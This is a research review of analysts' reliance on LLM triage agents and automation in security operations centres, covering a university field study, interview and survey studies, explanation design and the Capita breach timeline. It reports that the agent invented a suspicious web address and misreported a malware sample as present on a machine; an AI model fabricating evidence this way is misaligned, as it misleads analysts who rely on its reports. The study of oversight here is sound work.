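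| Part of the draft | Tickets in which the analyst kept it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content, in whole or in part | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommendation | 74 | 69% |

Analysts tended to either keep a draft nearly whole or do without it. They filed the text verbatim in 35 tickets, used some of it in 63 and wrote their own report in 10. The researchers also scored how similar each draft was to the filed report. A report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it still names the same machines and addresses. 59 tickets scored at least 95%, and 28 scored below 75%. In the most common type of edit, made in 20 tickets, analysts changed little except the recommendation.

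Analysts often kept most of the machine's text even when they changed its verdict. The median similarity between the draft and the filed report was 97.4% when the two verdicts matched and 96.4% when only one of them was "uncertain". It fell to 67.9% when one verdict was malicious and the other benign. Text reuse is a poor measure of who reached the verdict, because an analyst can file the machine's whole investigation and draw a different conclusion from it.

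The paper's counts imply this breakdown of the verdicts:

| Verdict in the draft | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The 67% is an average of two very different rates. Analysts kept every benign verdict but only 34 of the other 70 (49%). Of the 36 they changed, they made 34 less serious and two more serious.

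The figure for recommendations also includes benign drafts, which recommend no action and so give the analyst nothing to delete. Analysts deleted the proposed action in 34 of the other 70 drafts, about half. In two of those cases the action, such as disabling the user's account, had already been taken. The researchers found no ticket in which an analyst added a stronger action than the Companion had proposed.

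These changed verdicts are much better evidence of independent judgement than Stellar Cyber's 99.7% agreement rate, which could result from almost any amount of checking. Changing a verdict requires preferring another one, so these analysts must have formed their own view on at least a third of the tickets. They could still have used a quick rule of thumb. Lowering a verdict also saves work, since a benign ticket needs no follow-up, and the records don't show how much this influenced them.

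For the 38 benign drafts, the same reasoning gives a minimum of zero. The Companion may have been right every time, which is plausible in a queue of mostly harmless alerts, or the analysts may have seen little reason to question a report that let them close the ticket. Any intrusion the Companion missed would probably be among these 38, where the analysts' decisions give the least evidence of how carefully they checked.

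### What the analysts knew

Of the 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign, 15 came from the same detection rule. It looks for the default web addresses of Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer inside a private network reachable from outside. Attackers use these tunnels to control machines they have broken into, so the alert looks alarming and the Companion marked it as uncertain. But students at this university run their own devices and often have harmless reasons to set up a tunnel. The analysts knew this, but the Companion had no tool that could provide that information.

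These are the benign triggers that Alahmadi and colleagues' practitioners described, and here analysts used local knowledge to judge them. However, a particular tunnel may be hostile even if most are harmless. If one in 100 is hostile, closing each ticket is reasonable unless a missed attack is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At that rate, there is still a 14% chance that at least one of the 15 was hostile. One such ticket, reproduced in the paper, includes a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic is legitimate. The SOC can't confirm that from the general pattern, although the device's owner could.

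An analyst could write "tunnels are normal here" into the Companion's instructions. The Companion would then mark fewer of these tickets as uncertain, but the instruction would also apply to every later tunnel, much like a permanent exception to a detection rule.

In 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty and filed a benign verdict. This was reasonable if the analyst had information the software lacked, but the report is less useful if it doesn't give the analyst's reason. A colleague who reads it after a break-in will see a firm verdict and may not learn that the original text expressed uncertainty.

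Analysts also changed seven verdicts from malicious to benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of the seven a clear error by the Companion. In that case, a Windows computer had contacted a legitimate service that shows users their public internet address. The detection rule exists because some password-stealing malware uses the same service, and the alert linked to a sample of that malware as background reading. The Companion reported the sample as though it were on the computer, even though it had found no matching activity there and included that finding in its draft.

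The other six were judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already dropped incoming traffic that resembled an attack. The Companion labelled this traffic malicious, which describes the sender's apparent intent, while the analysts labelled it benign, which describes the result. Some of the disagreement may have been about what "benign" means. A separate category for failed attempts, like the one Yang and colleagues used, would make a SOC's records clearer.

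### The invented domain

In one tunnel ticket, the Companion flagged a web address as suspicious. The model had made up the address, which appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. But it had the right form for a Cloudflare tunnel and looked just like the genuine evidence in the draft. The analyst discovered the problem by asking where the address had come from.

Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. It shows that one analyst checked a detail that looked plausible. But that detail was the only fabrication the researchers identified in the 108 tickets, and one case is too few to estimate how often analysts would catch fabrications. The researchers could find fabrications by comparing the drafts with the stored search results, but they had no similar record of searches the agent should have run and didn't.

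### Did the screenshots win analysts over?

The first version of the Companion reported its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. Analysts always attached screenshots of the source pages to their own reports, and from 28 May 2026 the Companion did the same. A separate program opened the source page for each lookup and captured an image of it, so the language model could not have invented what the image showed.

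The Companion had been available for more than four weeks by then, but analysts had used it for only three of the study's 108 tickets. The median similarity between draft and filed report was 50.0% for those three and 96.7% for the 105 that came afterwards.

Three tickets are too few to establish a baseline. Their scores varied widely, with one above 95%, and replacing a couple of them could have changed the median a lot. The analysts also chose which tickets to try, and early users may have picked unusual ones or still been learning how the tool worked.

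The rise in use is stronger evidence because it is measured across all the SOC's tickets. The Companion's share was near zero in the first four weeks and reached 47.9% in the last four. But there was no comparison group of analysts who continued without screenshots. Over the same period, analysts gained experience, wrote their own instructions for the agent and got help from the researchers, who also revised the report's layout in July.

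If the screenshots did cause the change, there are two possible reasons. Banstola and colleagues argue that analysts could now verify the evidence without redoing the work. The new feature also saved analysts from taking the screenshots that ticket reviewers at this SOC expect. Analysts kept at least some of the Companion's images in 95 of the 105 later tickets, which fits both explanations. A SOC could test the two explanations by letting some analysts view the images but not attach them, and seeing whether those analysts still adopted the tool.

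A screenshot proves that a page exists, but not that it is relevant. In the password-stealer ticket, the Companion looked up the malware sample on a reputation service. An image of that page would have been genuine but unrelated to the computer in question. But screenshots can reveal a gap in a search. One analyst noticed from an image that a search had returned nothing because the agent had queried only one type of log.

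### Who chose the evidence?

Banstola and colleagues conclude that the Companion improved productivity "without overriding analyst judgment", and the changed verdicts support this conclusion. But an analyst can judge freely and still be working from evidence that someone else selected, and that selection may determine her conclusion.

In one example from the earlier paper by Banstola and colleagues, an alert suggested that someone was trying to attack a university web server by slipping database commands into a request. The agent relied on the alert and the sender's bad reputation, called the request malicious, and recommended isolating the server. A person noticed that the report lacked a crucial piece of evidence, the actual traffic, and told the agent to examine it. The request was for an image whose file name contained "Reverse(1)", which resembled a database command, and the agent changed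 its verdict to a likely false positive.

In the main study, analysts seldom gave that kind of direction. They sent the Companion a message after the opening request in only 17 of the 108 tickets. Roughly half of the interventions the researchers coded in those messages questioned the investigation, for example by asking for raw evidence or pointing out a missed step. Others supplied information or asked for a shorter report.

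Analysts did gather evidence in other ways. They added at least one screenshot of their own to 51 tickets, and in 12 they identified a device, a user or the contents of some traffic after the Companion's tools had failed to. They also restarted 14 tickets in a new conversation, nine of them with different instructions. In about half of the reports, therefore, both the analyst and the Companion had gathered evidence. Analysts may have used the extra screenshots to reach a verdict, or added them to document one they had already reached.

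The agent's instructions also determined what it searched for, in what order, and when it abandoned a line of inquiry. The researchers wrote the default instructions. In an early version, they told the model that the vast majority of tickets involved traffic to a malicious outside address, which favours one explanation from the start, but they also warned it against relying too heavily on reputation scores. Analysts could replace these instructions, and 55 of the 108 tickets ran under a version that an analyst had written. An analyst who decides in advance which records the agent should check keeps some control over the evidence, even if she sends the agent no messages later.

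Drafts generated under analysts' own instructions had a median similarity of 98.2% to the filed report, compared with 69.8% under the original default. Much of this difference may be due to formatting rather than growing trust, since the researchers' revised default changed only the report's layout and its drafts reached 94.2%. People are more likely to keep text that already looks the way they want.

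Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, saw a similar pattern during six months in a multinational company's SOC. Analysts disliked a tool for writing database searches when it relied mainly on the vendor's published examples. They used it more after the researchers added a place to paste logs and the analysts contributed examples from their own work. The SOC's director had told them to contribute, so the change was not entirely spontaneous. The study, which shares some authors with the university one, tracked whether analysts adopted the tools but does not report how often they disagreed with the output.

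### Willing users and unchecked verdicts

The university analysts chose when to use the Companion, so they may have given it tickets they expected it to handle well and worked on the unusual ones themselves. They also used it at their own risk, because the SOC had not officially adopted it. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that trust may change once management approves such a tool. An analyst told to use it by her employer might reasonably assume that someone else has checked it.

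The managers gave access only to more experienced analysts, all with at least six months in the SOC, because they would be less likely to miss the Companion's mistakes. This sensible precaution limits what we can learn from the study about beginners, and many SOCs would want such a tool because their tier-1 analysts are new. A newcomer might not know that tunnels are common on campus, and would have less basis for questioning a draft that labelled an alert benign.

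Speed is another reason for caution. The two heaviest users closed tickets a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes after loading them. They estimated that working by hand took 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes, respectively. The third user took 20.6 minutes, against estimates of 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. These times include interruptions and the agent's running time, so it is unclear how long anyone spent examining the evidence. One analyst said the tool left more time to go into depth, and later said they no longer worked tickets without it.

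Most importantly, nobody independently checked the verdicts. The analysts had read the drafts before they decided, so their agreement cannot establish that the Companion was right. They may also have been wrong when they disagreed with it. If one of the 34 verdicts they lowered concerned a real attack, lowering it made the result worse.

The researchers suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets. The most useful ones would be the 38 benign drafts and the 34 lowered verdicts. At 15 minutes each, those 72 tickets would take about 18 hours. The new analysts should not see the drafts or the filed reports. They would need the same local knowledge, however, or they would probably mark the tunnels as uncertain too.

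### When the analyst asks the questions

The Companion starts with a whole ticket. Earlier language-model tools left the investigation to the analyst and answered questions about parts of it. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors its clients' networks. Use was voluntary and very uneven, and one analyst sent around 600 queries.

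In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about computer commands, typically what a command did. In another 22% they asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% concerned code. Lochner and Keplinger (2025), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, used two automated methods to sort ten months of GPT-4 use at a major security provider by topic, and found that about 40% of the use consisted of making sense of complex strings of text.

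Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts wanted evidence and context and preferred to make the decision themselves. A simpler explanation is that analysts had little reason to ask for a verdict because GPT-4 couldn't examine the alert. It could explain a command, but it had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data.

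The 4% also covers only what analysts asked for, and GPT-4 may have given them more. When they asked what a command did, it often inferred the purpose behind the command and pointed out suspicious behaviour. Many answers also discussed risks and suggested next steps. An analyst who asks a neutral question and reads that a command "is trying to login" without a password has received part of a verdict. The researchers did not systematically classify the answers, and they had no measure of whether the analysts' decisions were correct.

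The logs offer a little evidence of how analysts react to early mistakes. Of 13 analysts who stopped using the model after a month or two, nine showed no sign of frustration. One stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another after the model refused a request. Two other analysts kept using it for months after apparent errors. According to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, a follow-up will use two years of data and compare the logs with analysts' own accounts, which may explain more of these choices.

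Analysts in both SOCs valued the help with evidence and writing. At eSentire, each query showed which part of the case an analyst was trying to understand, whereas at the university, one request started an entire investigation and the agent chose most of the questions.

### Software that structures the steps

Software can also guide an investigation without supplying an answer. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues first observed how analysts worked without such guidance. Five interns at a commercial SOC, each with about three months' experience, thought aloud while investigating alerts. Each of the 200 alerts went to two interns, giving 400 investigations. The researchers had replayed ten attacks into the system to produce 22 alerts that analysts ought to escalate. The other 178 came from the SOC's normal traffic.

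Left to themselves, the analysts worked in no consistent order and often relied on memory or assumptions. In 24 investigations, they cited a "page not found" response as a direct reason for dismissing an alert. One analyst went back and forth eight times between opening logs and checking addresses.

The researchers then built a support tool into the SOC's alert screen. It has a tab for each of four kinds of information and boxes for the analyst to tick once the information is collected. The tool fills in simple facts and prepares some searches, which the analyst runs with a click. It suggests an order but doesn't enforce it, and it gives no verdict or account of the attack. About a year after the first study, four different interns used the tool on 18 of the same alerts, again with two people on each, for 36 investigations in total.

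| Information the analyst collected | Alerts to escalate: without tool | Alerts to escalate: with tool | Alerts to dismiss: without tool | Alerts to dismiss: with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule detects and whether it applies | 80% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Related alerts, including earlier ones | 50% | 100% | 48% | 75% |
| What the internal machine was doing | 98% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| Evidence about the attack or attacker | 89% | 100% | 54% | 69% |

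The gains were clearest in the first two rows, which cover information that analysts had often skipped. Analysts also took fewer actions on alerts they should escalate, with a median of 5.5 with the tool and 8 without. Part of that drop may come from the prepared searches, since one click can replace several steps. The sample was only four people, and the researchers did not randomly assign analysts to use the tool.

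The tool still influences the analyst, because its designers decided which four kinds of information matter. But she explains the evidence and chooses the verdict herself, whereas the Companion's draft does both before she edits anything. The tool would also have prompted her to check how often an alert had occurred before, the kind of fact that settled the tunnel tickets.

Collecting more information does not guarantee a better verdict, and this study did not compare accuracy. But in an earlier experiment that Kersten and colleagues cite, junior analysts who followed the same four-part process had 167% higher odds of classifying an alert correctly, which would raise a success rate of 50% to about 73%.

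The structure did not reduce the number of actions analysts took on alerts they should dismiss, and it may have prolonged work on the simplest ones. One analyst found that no connection to the attacker had succeeded, which was enough to dismiss the alert, but continued checking whether the attacker's address was malicious. The researchers suggest that software should handle trivial alerts by itself. That would give analysts more time for difficult cases, but the SOC would first have to trust the software to recognise trivial alerts.

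## Interviews and surveys: what practitioners say about reliance

The university's tickets show when analysts overruled a machine-written draft, but rarely why. Interviewers can ask for reasons, and they can reach many more organisations than researchers who spend a year inside one SOC. However, interviews record what people believe about their own judgement, and analysts can't report following wrong advice if they didn't notice it was wrong.

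Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Seven were analysts. The others were engineers, managers, heads of security and members of red teams, who attack their own organisation to test its defences. The researchers excluded people who had not used language models. In interviews of about 80 minutes, participants listed possible uses for the models, rated each for impact and feasibility, sketched an ideal workflow and then argued against it. The interviewer then presented five risks, including over-reliance, and asked how serious each was.

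### From false alarms to missed attacks

In 2022, when Alahmadi and colleagues published their study, the familiar complaint was false alarms. Analysts spent much of their time validating alarms by hand. As Thurner and colleagues recount, studies from that period also found that few SOCs had adopted machine learning, partly because practitioners considered its alarms unreliable. (Not everyone shared the complaint. In a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues, practitioners did not see false positives as a primary problem.)

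Practitioners in the newer interviews worry instead that an analyst who trusts a model may not check an alert it calls benign, and so miss an attack. One head of security said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." When analysts distrusted alarms, they checked them and lost time on the false ones.

Participants liked language models for writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for core security decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Triage was a partial exception, because participants thought a model could do it usefully, especially with access to past cases, though a majority wanted it to assist analysts and not to act alone. Many complained that general-purpose models lacked information about their organisation. One SOC manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because large encrypted transfers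 at night fitted the pattern, which suggests that the invented 02:47 incident is plausible.

In almost all the interviews, participants gave over-reliance the highest risk rating. The interviewer's wording may have raised the ratings, since it defined over-reliance as "excessive dependence" that may reduce "necessary" oversight, which already implies harm. But the definition of hallucination, where a model makes things up, was just as negative, and participants still ranked over-reliance above it.

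Opinions also varied by job, with managers stressing the value of automation and analysts the need for manual checks. The heads of security argued that the number of alerts makes automation essential. The one who spoke of missed attacks works for a company with more than 150,000 employees, which already uses a language model to triage alerts about impossible travel. Many participants were willing to adopt the models despite their doubts, because they felt that competitors and attackers left them little choice. A SOC can therefore end up with tools that most of its analysts would not have chosen for the decisions they are responsible for.

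### Why practitioners think people over-rely

Most participants blamed over-reliance on people and their working conditions more than on the technology. Thurner and colleagues list seven causes, without saying how many participants named each:

| Cause | Practitioners' explanation |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less trust automated suggestions more than senior colleagues do |
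| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, people drift into accepting output uncritically |
| Time pressure | Busy analysts accept the output as a shortcut |
| Burnout and fatigue | Tired people have less capacity to evaluate critically |
| Presentation | An explanation can be coherent and still be wrong |
| Shared decisions | Analysts feel less accountable when an AI system shares the decision |

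A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. Much of the other evidence is about what participants expected to happen. One manager described how people might skip a review because the tool had worked so far, then keep skipping it until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing. The researchers classed this as anticipated rather than seen. They also marked a finding as based on experience if even one participant had experienced it, and the paper's reviewers objected that this can make a finding look better supported than it is.

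Some of the causes fit other evidence well. Time pressure has the effect that Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, and normalisation resembles what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance" before the Challenger disaster. The claim about expertise is weaker, because Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices. Experienced people may naturally attribute the problem to their juniors.

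The last cause in the table is in tension with Elish's argument about blame, because an analyst may feel less responsible for a verdict that software helped her reach, while her employer holds her just as responsible as before. Another head of security asked whether the analyst, the manager, the head of security or the vendor would be held responsible for a model's mistake, and had no answer.

Participants also disagreed about who should use the tools. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought the models were most useful to beginners. In one engineer's SOC, junior analysts can take questions to a searchable knowledge base instead of to senior colleagues, which frees the seniors for other work. But the juniors may then have fewer of the conversations that would have taught them to doubt an answer.

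### The safeguards they propose

Most participants wanted a person to verify a model's output before it took effect. Some said experienced colleagues already cross-checked the output by hand. Others suggested requiring two people to approve it, or using a second model to look for the first one's mistakes. Participants also proposed better data, explanations with sources, clear policies and awareness training.

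A majority of the practitioners thought that language models should lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. If a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm, lowering the escalation threshold is right. But the extra alerts go to the same analysts, and the practitioners listed time pressure among the causes. An analyst with 48 alerts in an eight-hour shift has ten minutes for each. If a more cautious setting doubles the number of alerts, she has five minutes for each and may start to pass them with little scrutiny. The university's Companion was cautious about tunnels, and analysts there got used to lowering its verdicts.

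One engineer reasoned that over-reliance would not matter if the models never made mistakes. That is true of a perfect model, but when a model improves and still makes some mistakes, analysts may check it less, which offsets part of the gain. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and analysts catch half of its errors, so 5% of verdicts are wrong. A better model is wrong in only 4% of cases, but analysts now trust it and catch only a tenth of its errors, so 3.6% of verdicts are wrong. A 60% drop in the model's errors therefore reduces the SOC's wrong verdicts by only 28%.

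Participants recommended much more than they used. Nearly all of them mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up relevant documents before it answers, but only one reported using it. Several suggested training a model further on a SOC's own data, but nobody had done it. Many advised running models on the organisation's own machines, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services in their SOC. One head of security reported that employees had forwarded data to private email accounts to put it into ChatGPT. Since staff got around such a plain rule, a rule to "verify all output" would also need enforcement.

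Tilbury and Flowerday, at the University of Tulsa, have written several papers on the subject. Their review, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, covers SOC automation from detection and correlation through to prioritisation and response, and discusses both problems among the consequences. In *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024), they propose four conditions for adopting automation safely:

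- task-based automation
- process-based automation
- appraisal of the automation's performance
- training analysts in the automated systems.

They want experienced analysts who are aware of their own thinking to stay at the centre of the work. Performance appraisal looks the most useful of the four, provided that a SOC appraises the software against verdicts analysts reached without seeing its answer. Training is the most doubtful, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it does not prevent automation bias, though it could still teach analysts where a particular tool tends to fail.

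A companion review, *Humans and Automation* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024), notes that analysts have reported missing, ignoring and failing to act on critical alerts, and links this to automation bias and complacency. That explanation fits an analyst who relies too much on the software and ignores an alert because the software ranked it low or recommended closing it. But an analyst may also ignore an alert because she trusts the software too little, perhaps after hundreds of false alarms.

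### Assistance or full automation?

The interviewees' preference for assistance does not match the largest survey. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025), Tilbury and Flowerday asked 720 analysts how they wanted people and automation to handle tasks at two stages of incident response. The analysts favoured either entirely human or fully automated handling and had little desire for anything in between.

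The two results may answer different questions. The survey covered automation in general, which can include a simple script that blocks a known bad address, while the interviews covered language models, which practitioners considered unreliable. A survey of 720 people also measures a group's preferences more precisely than 25 interviews can, but neither study shows how respondents behave when they use a tool.

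If analysts really dislike sharing tasks with a machine, that is a problem for the most popular safeguard, human review of the machine's verdict. Instead of reviewing the verdict, they might redo the investigation or accept the verdict whole. The university analysts' habit of keeping a draft almost entirely or discarding it would fit this, although they may simply have found the drafts either good or useless.

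### When an explanation earns acceptance

Many of the practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study wanted models to show their reasoning and sources. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) studied such explanations in *Too Much to Trust?*, using a survey with 248 responses and 24 interviews with SOC staff, who had one to seven years' experience. Their main claim is that participants were consistently willing to accept an AI system's output, even when it was less accurate, if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

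The published interviews give this little support. The closest statement is one analyst's view that extra information that was right 60% of the time could still save time on those occasions, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was right. This ignores the 40% of cases in which the information is wrong. If right information saves ten minutes and wrong information wastes ten, the average saving is two minutes, and it disappears if one of the mistakes hides an intrusion. Rastogi and colleagues did not vary a tool's accuracy and record what analysts accepted, so the claim concerns what people say they would do.

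In interviews, analysts said that during triage they preferred indicators of an attack and clear next steps to details of how the model worked, and some ignored long explanations. Analysts also wanted local context. One participant said that a confidence figure would mean more if the screen showed how the system had arrived at it.

The researchers used the interviews to draw a curve on which trust rises when explanations are moderately detailed and falls when they are too detailed. But trust only rises in the scores they publish, where the average among ten analysts is 4.8 out of 10 for explanations of low complexity, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. The paper omits some data for lack of space, and the missing scores may differ. Analysts' complaints about overload are still believable, but the curve is best read as a hypothesis.

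Rastogi and colleagues propose matching explanations to an analyst's tier. In their phishing example, a tier-1 analyst first sees a label, a threat score, a short summary and the instruction to isolate the device. The timeline of log records appears in the tier-2 view. This suits people in a hurry, but it gives the least experienced analyst a conclusion and an action before the evidence. Rastogi and colleagues warn that tier-1 analysts might place blind faith in an authoritative explanation they do not fully understand.

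### Faithful explanations and persuasive ones

A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output. Analysts usually can't see whether an explanation is faithful, though they can judge whether it persuades them to accept the output.

Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, make small changes to a model's input, observe how the output changes, and estimate how much each part of the input mattered. For a failed login, they might highlight the words "invalid user" and the source address. These estimates are approximate and can be poor. Other methods use the model's internal calculations, so their explanations are tied more closely to the computation. Defender's list of score components is more faithful still, because it shows terms from the sum that produces the score. A language model's written rationale may not be faithful, since the model can give a plausible reason that played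 no part in its answer.

A faithful explanation accurately describes why the system flagged something, but the verdict can still be wrong. "Flagged because this account has never signed in from this country" could be a faithful explanation of the 02:47 alert, even though the administrator was signing in while on holiday.

Rastogi and colleagues accidentally provide an example of a persuasive account that its evidence does not support. To show how a narrative could improve on raw alerts, they give three log lines: a failed login to an account, a successful switch from that account to full administrator rights, and an outgoing connection. Their narrative describes these as "brute-force access", then an increase in privileges, then "potential data exfiltration". But a brute-force attack involves many password guesses, while the log shows only one failed login, and no line shows the attacker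 getting in. The narrative also cites an attack technique for the Windows command shell, although the log comes from a Unix-type system. It reads much better than the log, and an analyst who asked only whether it was relevant and backed by evidence might well accept it.

If an explanation names the sender's domain as the reason for an alert, someone can test its faithfulness by changing the domain in a copy of the data and seeing whether the score falls. One of Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees had used feature scores to manipulate inputs in this way and said it increased their trust. Tier-1 analysts will rarely have time for this test, so the SOC's engineers would have to run it before analysts start using the tool.

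Two of Thurner and colleagues' participants were sceptical of explanations as a safeguard. One warned that a model's citations are not always reliable, and the other that a model can produce a good argument for a wrong answer. In the simulation by Malamas and Koutras, both the frequency of high-confidence alerts and the wording influenced reliance, although neither is evidence about the alert in question.

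Rastogi and colleagues also describe a pilot test of their own design, but don't give the number of participants. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with this design and 64% of the time with a basic interface. They present this as better-calibrated trust, but if the model is overconfident, analysts whose trust closely follows its confidence will be overconfident too.

### Can analysts explain their own verdicts?

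Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested whether analysts can supply good explanations, since it would be unfair to demand them from software if people cannot. In April 2025, 12 analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking region had 30 minutes to classify six real cases from their own SOC as true or false alarms and write down why. They had their usual tools and no AI, and completed questionnaires before and after the exercise.

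The analysts classified cases correctly in 60 of 72 judgements (83%). Calling every case a false alarm would have scored 67%, because four of the six cases were false alarms. Only 39% of the analysts' explanations identified the real cause. The gap between correct classification and correct explanation was widest for alerts set off by permitted developer activity, which 11 analysts classified correctly but only one explained correctly.

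Some of the poor explanations only repeated the alert's name or copied the SIEM's output. Another said a file was malicious because the security software had recognised it as malicious. These analysts relied on a machine's conclusion in a SOC that used no language model or other AI system, so this kind of reliance is older than the current tools.

The exercise was limited to one SOC and about five minutes per case, and it depended on researchers' judgement of what counted as a good explanation. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. Even so, the result makes the reasoning in a ticket a weaker test of whether the analyst reached the verdict herself. She may have done so by experience or intuition even if the ticket contains no sound reasoning. And once software writes the explanation, tickets will contain fluent reasoning whether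 or not the analyst understood it.

Participants' confidence and experience were poor predictors of how well they explained their reasoning. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations, while another who rated their own ability as low gave several good ones. The strongest participants compared several log fields and checked them against the database of the organisation's machines.

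### What people can report about their own bias

In the questionnaire after the exercise, analysts often blamed "missing information" for their uncertainty. Nearly all the information they named was in the logs or the database, but they hadn't found it. An interviewer relying only on their answers would have recommended more data, when the analysts needed help finding what was already there.

Automation bias is even harder to report, because an analyst who knew she was wrongly accepting a verdict would presumably stop. She can report only the mistakes she later discovers. Suppose one analyst wrongly accepts ten verdicts in a year and later learns of five, while another wrongly accepts 40 and learns of two. If both answer a survey honestly, the first will seem more biased even though she made fewer mistakes. Thurner and colleagues add that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they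 check a model's output, because professionals are expected to check it.

The same problem affects percentages from interviews about bias. Hagen, Øverlier and Helkala's *Human factors in AI-driven cybersecurity* (2025) examines cognitive biases and trust through 19 interviews. If ten of the 19 described automation bias, the result would be 53%, with a margin of about 29% to 76% even if the sample were random. According to Moosmann and colleagues' literature review, the participants were also a broad group of security specialists, not only SOC analysts. Even with a larger sample, the percentage would count people who recognise or mention a bias. It would not show how often the bias affects their verdicts, because people may recognise a rare bias and miss a common one.

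Self-report is better evidence on matters people can observe. Practitioners know which tools their SOC runs, whether a second person reviews closures, and whether their manager complains when the queue grows. They can describe a colleague's shortcuts, sometimes more frankly than their own. They can also suggest causes that researchers had not thought to test, such as feeling less accountable when software contributes to a decision.

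### Where statements and records disagree

Some of what practitioners say matches the records. They complain that models lack local knowledge, and the university analysts supplied it when they closed tickets about harmless tunnels. They also say they want to make the decisions themselves, and those analysts changed a third of the Companion's verdicts.

Practitioners say the greatest danger is a wrong "benign" verdict that lets an attack through, but this is also where their accounts least match what analysts do. The university analysts kept all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts, and Elastic's analysts clear most alerts with a single click. Those closures may all have been correct, but if fear of missing an attack governed how analysts check alerts, one would expect more sign of it in these cases.

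Interviewees also said little about the order of the queue. Model bias was among the risks they engaged with least, and many dismissed it. One engineer worried that a model helping to prioritise alerts might favour common threats over rare, sophisticated ones, but felt unable to do anything about it. The interviews were about language models, so the questions may not have prompted people to discuss the queue. Analysts may also not think of working down a list as relying on software, even though the list determines which incidents they never judge.

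A SOC could compare what analysts say with what they do by asking them at the end of a shift how many of the software's verdicts they had checked, then counting the log records they had opened. The count would miss some checks, such as phone calls. If analysts reported checking 30 verdicts and the logs showed searches for eight, the report would be accurate only if they had checked the other 22 by phone or in some other way that the logs don't record.

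## Incident reports: alerts that were raised and not acted on

After a serious breach, investigators can often determine to the minute when a tool raised an alert and when somebody acted on it. A regulator can also demand a SOC's staffing records and response targets, so it does not have to rely on what analysts say about their own habits. But investigations begin only after something has gone badly wrong, when investigators already know which alert mattered.

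In breaches at Capita, 3CX and Target, security software correctly reported an attack, but people did not act on it in time. Researchers call this disuse of automation, roughly the reverse of automation bias.

### Capita's 58 hours

Capita is a British outsourcing company with about 34,500 employees, and its work includes running pension schemes. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million over an attack in March 2023. The times in this table come from the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025).

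| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's laptop downloads a malicious file |
| 22 March, 08:00 | Detection software raises a "P2 – High" alert |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | A second alert informs the SOC that it has missed its response target |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The attackers sign in with an administrator account called "backupadmin" |
| 23 March, 13:06 | The software detects Qakbot, a known malware program, extracting passwords from the laptop's browsers |
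| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC quarantines the laptop |
| 29 March, 17:26 | The attackers start copying data out of the network |
| 31 March, 00:22 | They start deploying ransomware, which encrypts files |

P2 is the second-highest of Capita's four priority levels. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour, a target in line with those of the 16 other services the ICO used for comparison. It took 58 hours and 7 minutes to respond to this alert. By then the attackers had controlled an administrator account for more than two days, so isolating the laptop did not remove them from the network. They eventually stole data about 6,656,037 people.

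The alert's wording and rank do little to explain the delay. The alert included the phrases "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation", and the analyst had a written procedure to follow. Capita had no P1 alerts open at the time, so nothing in the queue had a higher priority.

Workload explains much more. Capita often had one analyst on each shift, whereas the ICO considered three typical for a company of its size. The notice cites industry studies suggesting that about 200 alerts a day require three to five analysts per shift. Over three eight-hour shifts, 200 alerts would leave a lone analyst about seven minutes for each one, and a team of three about 22 minutes. (The ICO redacted Capita's own alert counts.)

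Capita told the ICO that its SOC was handling far more alerts than usual, and the daily number of P2 alerts that March was double the average since September. But Capita met its target for 25% of P2 alerts in March and only 19% in January, when it had fewer alerts. It routinely missed the target, though a delay of 58 hours may have been exceptional.

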